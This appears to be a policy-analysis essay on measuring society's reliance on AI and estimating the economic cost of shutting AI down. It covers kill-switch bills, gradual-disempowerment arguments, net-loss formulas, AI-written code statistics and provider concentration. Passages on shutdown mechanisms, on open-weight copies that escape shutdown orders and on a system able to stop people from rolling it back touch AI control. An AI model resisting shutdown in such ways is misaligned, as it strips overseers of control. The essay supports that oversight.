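# Measuring Society's Reliance on AI and Estimating the Economic Cost of an AI Shutdown

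## What an AI shutdown is and what its cost includes

An AI shutdown is the deliberate switching-off of artificial intelligence services, either on a government's orders or by the choice of the company that runs them. It differs from an outage, which is an unplanned interruption of a service that users expect to get back. The cost of a shutdown includes the goods and services a country's firms would fail to produce, the things its households would go without, and perhaps some safety in hospitals. This cost depends on how much the country relies on AI and, more than people tend to expect, on which services are switched off.

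In the United States, legislators are considering the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the country's intelligence director, could then order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill was still in a House committee in late November and that a company that defied an emergency order would risk penalties of $20 million a day. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes two further bills from September and advises organisations to plan for a shutdown. That same month, a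 co-founder of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told the BBC that kill switches may need to be mandatory, according to AFP's *Can we shut down AI?* (2026).

An official with the power to shut down an AI system would have to weigh the harm the system might do against the harm of stopping it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, already use economic impact as a proxy for the severity of events in which people lose control of an AI system. The official would also need to know what the shutdown would cost. Without that information, the official may hesitate to order a shutdown that would cost little, or may order one that causes severe economic damage.

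### The claim that AI may become too costly to switch off

Writers on gradual loss of control argue that people may one day have good reason to switch AI off and find that they cannot afford to. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, wrote that societies could hardly withstand a cascade of automation failures without a large effort to reduce their dependence on machines, which "might itself be very expensive", and that states which put on the brakes would fall behind economically and militarily. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, add mechanisms: people stop investing in human skills that they expect AI to replace, and limits on AI sacrifice value, which gives everyone a reason to get round them. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, includes societal dependence among fifteen ways in which governments could lose the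 option of restraining AI, and rates it "difficult" to reverse. In a form that measurement can test, the claim is this: take one fixed shutdown, with the same systems, area, duration and notice, and estimate its net cost every year. The cost should rise as a share of national output, and the alternatives open to users should shrink. If the cost stays flat while use of AI grows, the claim fails for those years. (Whether cost outgrows adoption is a further question.)

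A rising cost would not by itself show that a shutdown is "too costly", because that also depends on how bad the danger is. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano named two obstacles to rolling back a powerful automated system: the lack of other options and the system's ability to stop anyone who tried. The second is not economic, so estimates of lost output don't measure it.

Other writers doubt that events would unfold this way. Carl Shulman, replying under Christiano's post, called the in-between scenarios unstable. He argued that people with fairly well aligned AI would use it to build better aligned AI and largely reverse the damage, while people who had lost the power to reverse it would go on to lose nearly all control. If Shulman is right, the long middle period in which a shutdown is possible but painful may hardly occur. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes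 the gradual scenarios and points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that people may be able to stop a system yet face strong pressure to keep it running, but denies that this outcome is inevitable, because independent fallback systems, retained expertise and rehearsed procedures all make an interruption cheaper. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is more pessimistic, and describes a point at which society has dismantled so much of what it needs to function without AI that reversal becomes "practically impossible". Much of this disagreement is about how fast alternatives to AI disappear, which can be measured.

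### Use and reliance

Use of AI and reliance on it can differ greatly. Use is how much work, code, decision-making or service passes through AI, regardless of what would happen without it. Reliance is how much would be lost if AI went away, after users had switched to whatever alternatives they have.

Suppose staff at a consultancy draft every email with AI. If the service stops, they write the emails themselves. At twenty emails a day and one extra minute each, every employee loses twenty minutes, or about 4% of an eight-hour day. Now suppose an insurer uses AI for only 5% of its claims, the complicated ones, but has dismissed the specialists who used to settle them. If the service stops, those claims stop too. The consultancy's rate of AI use is twenty times the insurer's, but its loss is slightly smaller. Its loss will also probably shrink as people get back into the habit of writing,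 whereas the insurer's will last until it finds and trains new specialists. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what failed AI systems leave behind, makes the general point that removing a system does not bring back the skilled staff, tacit knowledge or confidence in human judgement that it displaced.

Surveys of whether firms have adopted AI would rank these two in the wrong order. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) proposes that financial firms classify each AI dependency by how critical the service is and how easily the firm could substitute something else for the AI. The consultancy could easily replace the AI it uses for emails, but the insurer's claims service is critical and has no substitute for AI. The insurer's dependency would be almost entirely left out of a headcount of AI users.

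Keeping the specialists on the payroll may not be enough either, because skills fade. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models this with four quantities: *h*, the share of cases that people work themselves; *π*, the rate at which the AI fails; *φ*, the speed at which people learn; and *γ*, the speed at which unused skill decays. Skill holds steady only if

φπh ≥ γ(1 − h), which rearranges to h ≥ γ / (φπ + γ).

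Suppose, for illustration, that people gain and lose skill at the same rate. If the AI fails in half of all cases, people must handle 67% of cases themselves to stay competent. If it fails in one case in ten, they must handle 91%. Better AI therefore makes the human fallback harder to preserve. This result relies heavily on the assumption that learning depends on the AI's failures, and a doctor who reads scans alone presumably learns from the easy ones too. Still, it is a reason to test what staff can do without AI before counting them as a fallback.

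### The choices that define a shutdown

"Switching AI off" could describe anything from a nuisance to a national emergency. A definition has to specify which systems stop and how completely, in which countries, for how long, after how much warning, and what happens to copies that a shutdown order cannot reach.

The narrowest shutdown removes a single model, as in the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5. A wider one covers everything a provider offers, or all frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. The widest covers all machine learning, which is any software that learns from data instead of following hand-written rules. This includes spam filters, fraud checks on card payments and demand forecasts for supermarkets. The AI Kill Switch Act is aimed roughly at frontier models. According to Broadband Breakfast, it applies only if training the system cost more than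 $100 million in computing and, where the operator offers it to others, the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. An order under the Act would not cover a bank's in-house fraud model.

Stopping the training of new models is different from stopping the models that people already use. Under the plan that Barnett analyses, states would prohibit training above a set amount of computing but allow inference, the running of finished models, unless those models were catastrophically dangerous. Today's users would lose little at first beyond future improvements. If states could not trust the monitoring of chips, they might as a last resort power the chips off, which would also remove the economic benefits of inference. Figures for the cost of "pausing AI" and of "switching off AI" therefore cover quite different losses.

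The effects of a shutdown also depend on how it is carried out. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes escalating responses to an out-of-control system. A developer can shut down a model, a data center operator can shut down a facility, network companies can disconnect the facility, and a utility or government can cut it off from the grid. The paper describes cutting the power as the least precise and most costly step. It shuts down whatever else the building hosts, and backup generators may keep the targeted system running anyway.

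A shutdown can also be partial. The bill's wording includes throttling, and a provider could replace a strong model with a weaker one. These losses are hard to see. Shelby points out that an AI system can keep answering on time and in the right format while its answers get worse, so monitoring built to detect downtime shows the service as healthy.

If one country shuts down AI alone, its firms can still buy AI from abroad unless it blocks that too. If it does, foreign competitors keep a tool that its own firms have lost, which raises Christiano's worry about falling behind. If every country shuts down AI together, none gains this advantage, but firms have no foreign supplier to turn to.

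A longer shutdown does more damage but also gives firms more time to adapt. An hour's interruption mostly delays work. Over a month, firms miss deadlines and lose customers, though they also find workarounds. After a permanent shutdown the economy would reorganise, and the yearly loss might settle well below twelve times the first month's loss. Advance notice reduces the loss because firms can do some of that reorganising beforehand, by exporting their data, signing up with another supplier and calling back people who know the old process. An emergency order is likely to give them very little notice.

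Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run them. Barnett notes that the weights of the leading open-weight models total around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A frontier model that took 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train can run on a cluster of only a few. A shutdown order addressed to providers would leave downloaded copies working. Users could fall back on these copies, which would lower the cost of the shutdown but also make it less effective if the danger lies in what such copies can do.

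The cost of an AI shutdown depends on which systems stop, for how long, and with how much notice. In one case, a regulator gives a week's notice and suspends one provider's newest model for a single working day. Most users switch to a rival's model or to the previous version, and much of the remaining work waits until the next day. In another case, a government bans all machine learning for a month without warning. Users have no rival model to switch to, banks must approve payments without their usual fraud checks, and the staff who might step in are all needed at once. Both are AI shutdowns, but a single cost figure would be meaningless for at least one of them.

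### The kinds of cost

Even for one exactly specified shutdown, "cost" can refer to several overlapping amounts, so adding them all up overstates the total.

The most familiar measure is lost gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces. The usual mistake is to count spending on AI twice. If a law firm fails to deliver $1,000 of advice to a household, and would have spent $50 on AI to prepare it, the loss is $1,000, which already includes the AI provider's lost $50. GDP also counts overtime and emergency repairs as production, so lost GDP can understate the damage.

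Consumer surplus is the value that users get from a service beyond what they pay for it. As an illustration, someone who pays $20 a month for an assistant worth $90 to them loses $70 a month when it shuts down, because they keep the $20. With a free service, the whole value is surplus, and GDP may barely fall if the service disappears. Estimates based only on GDP therefore tend to understate what households lose. Estimates that add surplus to GDP have to exclude the value people get from AI at work, because their employers' output already includes it.

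Insured loss is the portion of the loss that insurers reimburse. A payout shifts the loss from the policyholder to the insurer but doesn't change the country's total loss. If few policies cover AI shutdowns, insured loss can be close to zero even after a very damaging one.

An estimate of a shutdown's cost should list deaths and injuries separately. Economists can convert them into money using what people will pay for small reductions in the risk of dying, and this is sensible for some purposes. But the conversion hides how many people would be killed or injured, which readers need to know to tell whether a shutdown would close emergency rooms or only slow down marketing departments.

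Finally, the cost includes restarting. Firms have to reconnect their systems, check that the outputs are still sound and deal with whatever went wrong during the shutdown.

### From gross loss to net loss

Gross loss is the value of all the work that would have passed through the missing services, on the assumption that users simply stop and never catch up. It follows from use. Real users do better than that. They turn to a fallback, which may be another model, older software, human labour or waiting. And once service returns they make up some of the lost output, which is called recapture. The basic identity is

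net loss = gross loss − what fallback saves − what is recaptured + restart costs.

The same identity can be written as N = G(1 − f)(1 − r) + R, where *G* is the gross loss, *f* is the share of it that fallback saves, *r* is the share of the remainder that users recapture, and *R* is restart costs. The two cases appear again below, with invented figures and 21 working days in the month.

| Illustrative figures | One model, one day, a week's notice | All machine learning, one month, no notice |
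|---|---|---|
| Gross loss | $2,000 million | $252,000 million |
| Saved by fallback | $1,700 million (85%) | $126,000 million (50%) |
| Recaptured | $180 million (60% of the rest) | $12,600 million (10% of the rest) |
| Restart costs | $10 million | $15,000 million |
| Net loss | $130 million | $128,400 million |

Per working day, the month-long ban has six times the gross loss of the one-day suspension but about 47 times the net loss. Multiplying the one-day net loss by six for the wider scope and by 21 for the longer period would give roughly $16 billion, an eighth of the figure in the table. Fallback and recapture get worse as the shutdown gets bigger, so scaling up the net loss from a small interruption underestimates the loss from a large one.

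The order of the subtractions also matters, because recapture applies only to the losses that remain after fallback. If the 60% were applied to the whole $2,000 million in the small case, the country would appear to profit from the suspension. Fallback also costs money, so a firm that pays $30,000 in overtime to rescue $100,000 of work saves only $70,000. Fallback that works for one firm may not work for the whole economy. A company that switches to a second provider when its first goes down may lose almost nothing, but if every customer of the first provider switches on the same morning, the second may not have the capacity to serve them.

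Some losses cannot be recaptured: a factory can make up lost production with an extra shift, but an emergency service cannot go back and answer the calls it missed. In a permanent shutdown *r* is zero by definition, since service never returns, and *R* becomes the cost of rebuilding the older way of working through hiring, retraining, and writing down procedures that only former employees remember. The rest of the loss recurs each year, so any estimate of the total depends on how quickly the analyst expects the economy to adapt.

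## Measuring how much work, code and decision-making passes through AI

The gross loss from an AI shutdown depends on how much work, code and decision-making passes through AI, so estimating the cost starts with measuring that. Published figures vary widely. Estimates of the share of code written in the first half of 2026 that passed through AI range from about 0.5% to about 90%. All of them could be right, because they measure different things in different places.

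### AI-written code

Software is the easiest work to measure because developers keep it in repositories, which record every change. A developer saves related edits as a commit, then opens a pull request, which asks colleagues to check the edits and merge them into the main project. The team periodically packages the project as a release that people can install. Analysts can look for AI use at any of these stages.

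Companies report the highest shares of AI-written code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google (2026) reports that 75% of its new code is AI-generated. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) states that OpenAI also reports a share of 75% or more.

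These statements are hard to compare. *Google CEO Says 75% of New Code Is AI-Generated* gives a figure of 65% for both Snap and Meta, but Snap's is a share of new code, while Meta's is a target for the share of engineers who use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit. If Meta's engineers all wrote equal amounts of code and only just met the target, the AI-assisted share could be as low as about 49% (0.65 × 0.75). Companies may also differ on whether they count a line that a developer accepted from an autocomplete tool and then rewrote. Outsiders can't check the figures, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all sell coding tools, which gives them a reason to report high ones.

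He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied the internal records of one mid-sized business software company. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from near zero to about 90% by April 2026. The researchers had no control over how the company assigned this label. The company gives its developers AI tools without spending limits, so the researchers treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

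A second approach is to train a classifier to recognise AI-written code. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained one on pairs of human and AI code written to do the same job. The human code consisted of functions (self-contained blocks of code) written in the programming language Python in 2018, before capable AI tools existed. To produce the AI versions, one language model described each function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description. The classifier scored 0.964 on unseen examples, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers then ran it on 31 million functions from GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. By December 2024, AI wrote an estimated 30.1% of the Python functions from US contributors, compared with 24.3% in Germany and 11.7% in China.

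Even a good classifier makes mistakes, and they don't cancel out. Let *p* be the true share of AI-written code, *s* the share of AI-written functions that the classifier catches, and *e* the share of human-written functions that it flags by mistake. The share it flags in total is

q = sp + e(1 − p), which rearranges to p = (q − e) / (s − e).

Suppose the classifier flags 34% of functions as AI-written, catches 90% of AI code and wrongly flags 10% of human code. The true share is then 30%. If human coding style has changed since the training data was collected, and the classifier now wrongly flags 20% of human code, the true share is only 20% at the same 34% flag rate. Daniotti and colleagues added some human-written functions from 2022 and 2024 to their training set to limit this problem.

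Detectors of AI-written code can give badly misleading results. In *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran existing detectors on eight well-known repositories, with no code of known origin to check the results against. The share of code flagged as probably AI-written fell between 2021, when the first AI coding assistants had barely appeared, and 2025. AI use is very unlikely to have fallen over that period, so the detectors were probably responding to something else about the code, such as how repetitive it is.

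The third approach counts signatures left by coding agents, which write and edit whole files on instruction. These agents often sign their work, for example with a line that names Claude as co-author of a commit. A signature is good evidence that an agent took part, but plenty of AI use leaves no signature, so these counts are lower bounds.

*A Year of AI Disclosure in Critical Packages* (2026) counts AI signatures in 5,682 repositories behind the components that other software depends on most. They appeared on 0.48% of commits in August 2025 and 5.32% in July 2026. An earlier count by the analyst firm RedMonk found them on under 1% of commits in fifteen large projects. When the author reran both counts to explain the difference, looking for more kinds of signature added about half a percentage point, and switching from RedMonk's projects to the wider sample added about three. More than half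 of the active repositories in the wider sample had no signed commits all year, and ten repositories supplied 41% of all signed commits.

The choice of signature matters much more for some agents. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories using several methods. They found 850,157 commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Searching by the agent's own account, as most adoption studies do, would have found 3.3% of them. By December 2024, the code editor Cursor had left configuration files in 28,909 projects but no commits that they could attribute to it. OpenAI's Codex appears often in pull requests and hardly ever in commits, while Claude Code shows the reverse pattern, so counting only pull requests or only commits misses most users of one major tool.

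In the most recent count, Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) reports that 17.8% of 1,990 public pull requests sampled up to late November carried an agent's mark. If the sample is random, sampling error is under two percentage points either way, so detection failures are a bigger worry. Amplifying's figures show Jules, a Google agent, falling by almost 100% in four weeks to nine pull requests a week, yet the commentary describes Jules as growing fast. It seems likelier that Amplifying lost the signal it uses to detect Jules than that most users left. Amplifying also reports that 30.1% of October's pull requests in 32 programming languages carried a mark, which is hard to reconcile with 17.8% a month later unless the two samples differ a lot.

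Researchers can also count the projects that use coding agents. *Agentic Much?* (2026) estimates that 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted them. *Agentic Very Much!* (2026) reports that adoption was more than twice as high in a later sample of newly created projects, with strong signs that some use went undetected. Project counts are a very rough measure because adopters range from projects with a handful of agent commits to projects where agents co-wrote most commits, as *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out.

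| What is counted | AI share | Date | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests at one software company (He and colleagues) | About 90% | April 2026 | Unusually keen adopter |
| Code merged at Anthropic | Over 80% | May 2026 | Company's own definition |
| US Python functions on GitHub (Daniotti and colleagues) | 30.1% | December 2024 | False positives; predates coding agents |
| Public pull requests on GitHub (Amplifying) | 17.8% | November 2026 | Misses unsigned use |
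| Pull requests at leading open-source AI projects (Bodkin and colleagues) | 17% | April–June 2026 | Misses unsigned use |
| Commits to critical packages (*A Year of AI Disclosure in Critical Packages*) | 5.32% | July 2026 | Misses unsigned use; a few projects dominate |
| Commits to RedMonk's fifteen projects, as recounted in the same work | 0.54% | January–June 2026 | Few, long-established projects |

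For a shutdown estimate, the signature counts are useful for tracking growth if the tools keep signing in the same way, but they shouldn't be used to estimate the level of use. The company figures are probably closer to that level at the firms that report them, though they shouldn't be applied to a bank or a hospital.

### Why code counts overstate reliance

If AI writes 30% of a country's code, a shutdown would reduce its software output by less than 30%, because developers would write some of that code themselves and would not need some of the rest. Daniotti and colleagues compared the same developers at different levels of AI use and found that using AI for 30% of functions raised their number of commits by only 2.4%, which they consider a conservative estimate. Averaging one field experiment and two natural experiments by other researchers gives 8.2%.

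*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined whether the extra code led to more finished software. It used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, including Microsoft's records of who used which AI tool. It matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, when far fewer people had access to it, and compared their later output. With autocomplete and both kinds of coding agent, commits rose by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%. The number of new apps in four large app stores also grew, but total use of new apps did not.

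If a shutdown simply reversed these gains, an adopter would lose 64% of commits (180/280) but only 23% of releases (30/130). An estimate based on commits would therefore be almost three times too high. There are some gaps in the evidence. The study leaves out enterprise and internal software, where much of the economic value probably lies. And the most autonomous agents can't publish releases themselves, so the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for them, as Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

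Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with fresh effort, such as reviewing and testing. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A*, and effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here *θ* is how heavily the next stage depends on the code it receives, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily code can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate *σ* at 0.25, which is low and makes *ρ* equal to −3. With an illustrative *θ* of 0.5, the next stage produces 24% more if AI multiplies code by 2.8. If AI produced unlimited code, it would produce only 26% more, because reviewers could not get through all the code.

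By the same formula, losing AI could reduce output by more than adopting it raised output. If AI stops and developers go back to writing as much code as they used to, output at the next stage falls from 1.24 to 1, a loss of 19%. If they can write only half as much as they used to, because they are out of practice or their employer has cut staff, output falls to 0.61, a loss of 51%. The loss is this large because a shortage of code makes code the bottleneck, whereas extra code adds little when other stages are the bottleneck. The small rise in releases is therefore evidence of shallow reliance only if developers can still work at their old pace.

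He and colleagues found a similar gap inside a single company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told staff to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. Pull requests per active developer roughly doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers compared developers with themselves before and after they adopted AI, and with colleagues in the same month, and attribute about a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Reversing that increase would reduce pull requests by about 32%, even though about 90% of them carried the AI label. The heaviest quarter of users gained far more than the average, and light users gained nothing. Spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold over roughly the same period, so it would have been an even worse measure of reliance than the label.

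Other results from the same company suggest that reliance could be greater than these output figures imply. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Many human reviewers now approve changes without comment. The rate of reversed changes stayed flat, which is encouraging, but AI was available to write, check and repair the code during that period, and a shutdown would remove both AI coding and the main form of review.

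Bodkin and colleagues report something similar in open-source AI projects. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by more than half between early 2024 and June 2026, whether or not the code showed signs of AI. The drop doesn't prove that people understand the code less, since reviewers may have less to object to. But Bodkin and colleagues also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library ended up worse at reading and debugging code. If AI were shut down, a company whose developers had lost this understanding would have to maintain a large body of unfamiliar code by hand.

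### Work

Outside software, most evidence comes from surveys. About a quarter of US businesses tell the Census Bureau that they use AI, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and that 16% used it daily. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, estimates from a survey that US workers spent 5.7% of all work hours using generative AI in August 2025, up from 4.1% in November 2024.

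These seemingly contradictory figures can all describe the same economy. For example, an economy might have four firms, three of which have 10 employees each and don't use AI. The fourth has 170 employees, of whom 100 use AI at least occasionally, including 30 who use it every day for a third of their working time. In this economy, 25% of firms use AI, 50% of workers use it at least occasionally, 15% use it daily, and it is involved in a little over 5% of work hours. The share of workers is higher than the share of firms because a business survey counts the large firm once, while a worker survey counts all of its staff. A question about occasional use also groups someone who once asked a chatbot for a synonym with someone who delegates work to it all day.

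Of these measures, the share of hours comes closest to what is needed to estimate the cost of a shutdown. However, it treats all hours as equally valuable and misses work that AI does unsupervised. An agent that runs all night takes up perhaps ten minutes of an employee's time. As agents take on longer tasks, hours of human use could level off or fall while the amount of work that passes through AI keeps growing.

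People also misreport their own use. Some hide it because they expect disapproval, according to research that Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) cite in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*. Others may not know that a product they use contains AI. Surveys about work also leave out much of people's AI use. In late 2024, 26.4% of employed Americans had used generative AI at work, while 33.7% of all respondents had used it outside work. Blank and colleagues avoid self-reports by tracking browsing on the home computers of more than 200,000 US households. Their data record when people visit ChatGPT and what they were doing just before and after, but exclude phone use. A shutdown estimate based on employment surveys will miss household use, whose value mostly appears as consumer surplus.

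AI providers hold the most detailed records. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, and reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. This average covers only people who chose to use one specialised product, so it does not show how heavily everyone else relies on AI. A provider also cannot see whether a user has a second subscription. OpenAI's data have a different bias because, as Blank and colleagues note, 69% of messages in its consumer app are not about work. Multiplying total messages by a value per work task would therefore overstate the app's role in production.

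Some analysts use exposure scores, which rate how much of each occupation's work AI could do. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reviewed these scores and found that they measure whether automation is technically feasible but ignore the costs, laws and habits that determine whether anyone adopts it. The scores are useful for forecasting, but they don't belong in an estimate of what a shutdown would cost this year because they include work that nobody uses AI to do.

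### Decisions and services

A shutdown would also interrupt decisions such as whether to approve a payment, remove a post or call a patient back for another scan. AI can either advise a person who then decides or make the decision automatically. Without the advice, the person can still decide, but more slowly and perhaps less well. If an automatic system stops, no decision is made unless someone takes over, and there may be no one available to do that.

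Merging code is one of the few decisions that outsiders can observe in bulk. Amplifying examined 268 pull requests that coding agents wrote and developers merged into established public repositories in August 2026. A human other than the author had reviewed 44% of them. The rate varied a lot by tool. Nearly all of Copilot's pull requests had been reviewed, while most of Codex's were merged without review. The share of work that AI produces is therefore a poor estimate of the share it approves.

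Companies sometimes grade autonomy more finely. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic reported that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work and at least "collaborates" on more than 90%. Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises and approves the result. The AI share of the same work is therefore 26% or over 90%, depending on whether an analyst counts only the work Claude leads or also the work it collaborates on.

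The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, asked firms to list their uses of AI. About 55% of these uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Only 17% relied on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind generative AI. If all machine learning stopped, most of the AI uses a British bank would lose would therefore be of an older kind, which surveys about chatbots and assistants leave out.

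A list of uses doesn't show how much passes through each one. A fraud model that checks every card payment counts as one use, and so does a chatbot for the legal department. Mastercard reported in 2024 that its fraud-screening system scored 143 billion transactions a year. Each decision takes a fraction of a second, and few cardholders would tell a pollster that they had used AI that day.

For other services, the published figures mostly come from individual companies and have different denominators:

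- **Credit:** Upstart, a US lending platform, reported in 2024 that about 90% of its loans were fully automated. It built its business on automation, so this is no guide to an ordinary bank.
- **Insurance claims:** In a 2022 survey by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, 88% of US car insurers used AI or machine learning, or planned to use or explore it. This doesn't reveal how many claims AI settles.
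- **Content moderation:** TikTok reported in 2025 that automation identified and removed over 85% of the content it took down for breaking its rules. The figure leaves out posts that moderators examined and allowed, which may take up much of their time.
- **Customer support:** The payments company Klarna reported in 2024 that an AI assistant handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month. Chats differ in difficulty, and the remaining third probably included the hardest.
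- **Public administration:** US federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI in their 2024 inventories. These are counts of systems, so a tool that summarises memos weighs as much as one that screens benefit claims.

Medical imaging has better evidence, because researchers have run randomised trials. In a Swedish breast cancer screening trial of about 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues (2023) had AI sort every scan in one group by risk. Two radiologists read each high-risk scan and one read each of the others, whereas standard practice is for two to read every scan. This reduced the number of readings by 44%. If the AI stopped, clinics would need about 80% more readings (1/0.56 = 1.79) to return to two per scan. A hospital that had kept its radiologists could manage this with delays, but one that had let them go would have to choose between a long queue and a lower standard.

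Advice can also turn into automatic decision-making without any change to the software. If a reviewer approves nearly every recommendation within seconds, the organisation records a human decision, but the AI has in effect made it. The silent approvals that He and colleagues found may be an example. An organisation could test for this by planting wrong recommendations and counting how many its reviewers catch.

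### A worked indicator table

The table below describes claims handling at an imaginary insurer. All the figures are illustrative.

| Task | Claims that AI touches | Claims it finishes without human review | Time until a stoppage hurts | Share of normal volume that staff could do by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | 90% | 70% | One day | 60% |
| Screening for fraud | 100% | 85% | One hour | 5% |
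| Settling small claims | 60% | 50% | Two days | 40% |
| Assessing injury claims | 30% | 0% | One week | 90% |
| Writing to customers | 95% | 20% | Half a day | 90% |

The insurer can take the second and third columns from its system logs. For the fourth, managers must judge how long work can pile up before customers or regulators notice. For the last column, the insurer should run a drill in which staff work without AI for a day, because unused skills fade. The drill should cover all the tasks at once, because testing them one at a time counts employees twice if the same people would have to read documents and settle claims.

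Staff could write 90% of the letters without AI, but they could check only 5% of claims for fraud by hand, and a backlog would begin within an hour. Every claim has to pass this check before the insurer pays, so the whole department would slow to 5% of normal. A manager could suspend the check and accept more fraud. Small claims would then run at 40% of normal, limited by the number of people who can settle them, and injury claims at 60%, limited by document reading. Whether the manager suspends the check would affect the cost of a shutdown more than any figure in the first column.

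### Whether to build a composite index

Newspapers and ministers would like a single number for how much a country relies on AI. Analysts usually produce one by putting several indicators on a common scale, weighting them and adding them up. For the insurer, an analyst might average the last column and report that staff could handle 57% of the work by hand. The true figure with the fraud check in place is 5%. The average is too high because the tasks form a chain and are not independent.

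An index's rankings also depend on the weights given to its components. Suppose an index combines breadth of AI use with the share of work that nobody could do by hand. On illustrative scores out of 100, marketing gets 90 for breadth and 10 for irreplaceable work, while claims handling gets 40 and 80. With equal weights, claims handling scores 60 and marketing scores 50. If breadth gets a weight of 80%, marketing scores 74 and claims handling 48. Marketing ranks higher once the weight on breadth passes about 58%, and no evidence about AI can show whether 50% or 60% is correct.

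The only defensible weight for each task is the output the country would lose per day if that task stopped. But an analyst who knew those amounts could add them up, allow for the links between tasks, and publish a cost in dollars, which would make the index redundant.

A regulator might still want an index to follow one sector from year to year, and fixed weights would at least make it consistent. Even so, publishing the separate indicators seems better to me than publishing the total.

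If all the indicators rise, the index will rise whatever the weights, and a reader can already see that from the table. If some rise while others fall, the direction of the index depends on the weights chosen.

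## Measuring provider concentration and what users could fall back on

Two firms can send the same amount of work through AI and lose very different amounts when a service stops. One switches to a second provider within minutes and loses almost nothing. The other's backup provider rents space in the same data center as its main provider, so both go down and the firm loses a day of work. To estimate reliance from use, an analyst needs to know which services would fail together and how well users could manage with whatever was left.

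### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared market shares in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. Suppose four model providers have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Now suppose the two largest rent their computers from the same cloud company, while the other two each use a different one. The shares by cloud are 70%, 20% and 10%, and the HHI is 4,900 + 400 + 100 = 5,400. A failure at the shared cloud company can stop 70% of use, compared with 40% for a failure at the largest model provider.

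If a firm's chance of failing is proportional to its size, the HHI divided by 10,000 gives the average share of use that one failure would stop. This share is 30% when use is grouped by provider and 54% when it is grouped by cloud. If all four providers are equally likely to fail, the average loss is 25% whatever their shares. A shutdown order aimed at the most capable model will probably affect a large provider, so weighting by size suits a shutdown better than a random breakdown.

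The HHI also ignores spare capacity. If a share *s* of all use fails, and the surviving services can take on extra work equal to a fraction *k* of their normal load, the share left stranded is

s − k(1 − s), or zero if that is negative.

With 20% spare capacity, losing the largest provider leaves 28% of all use unserved (0.40 − 0.12). Losing the shared cloud leaves 64% unserved (0.70 − 0.06), because more users need a replacement and less spare capacity remains.

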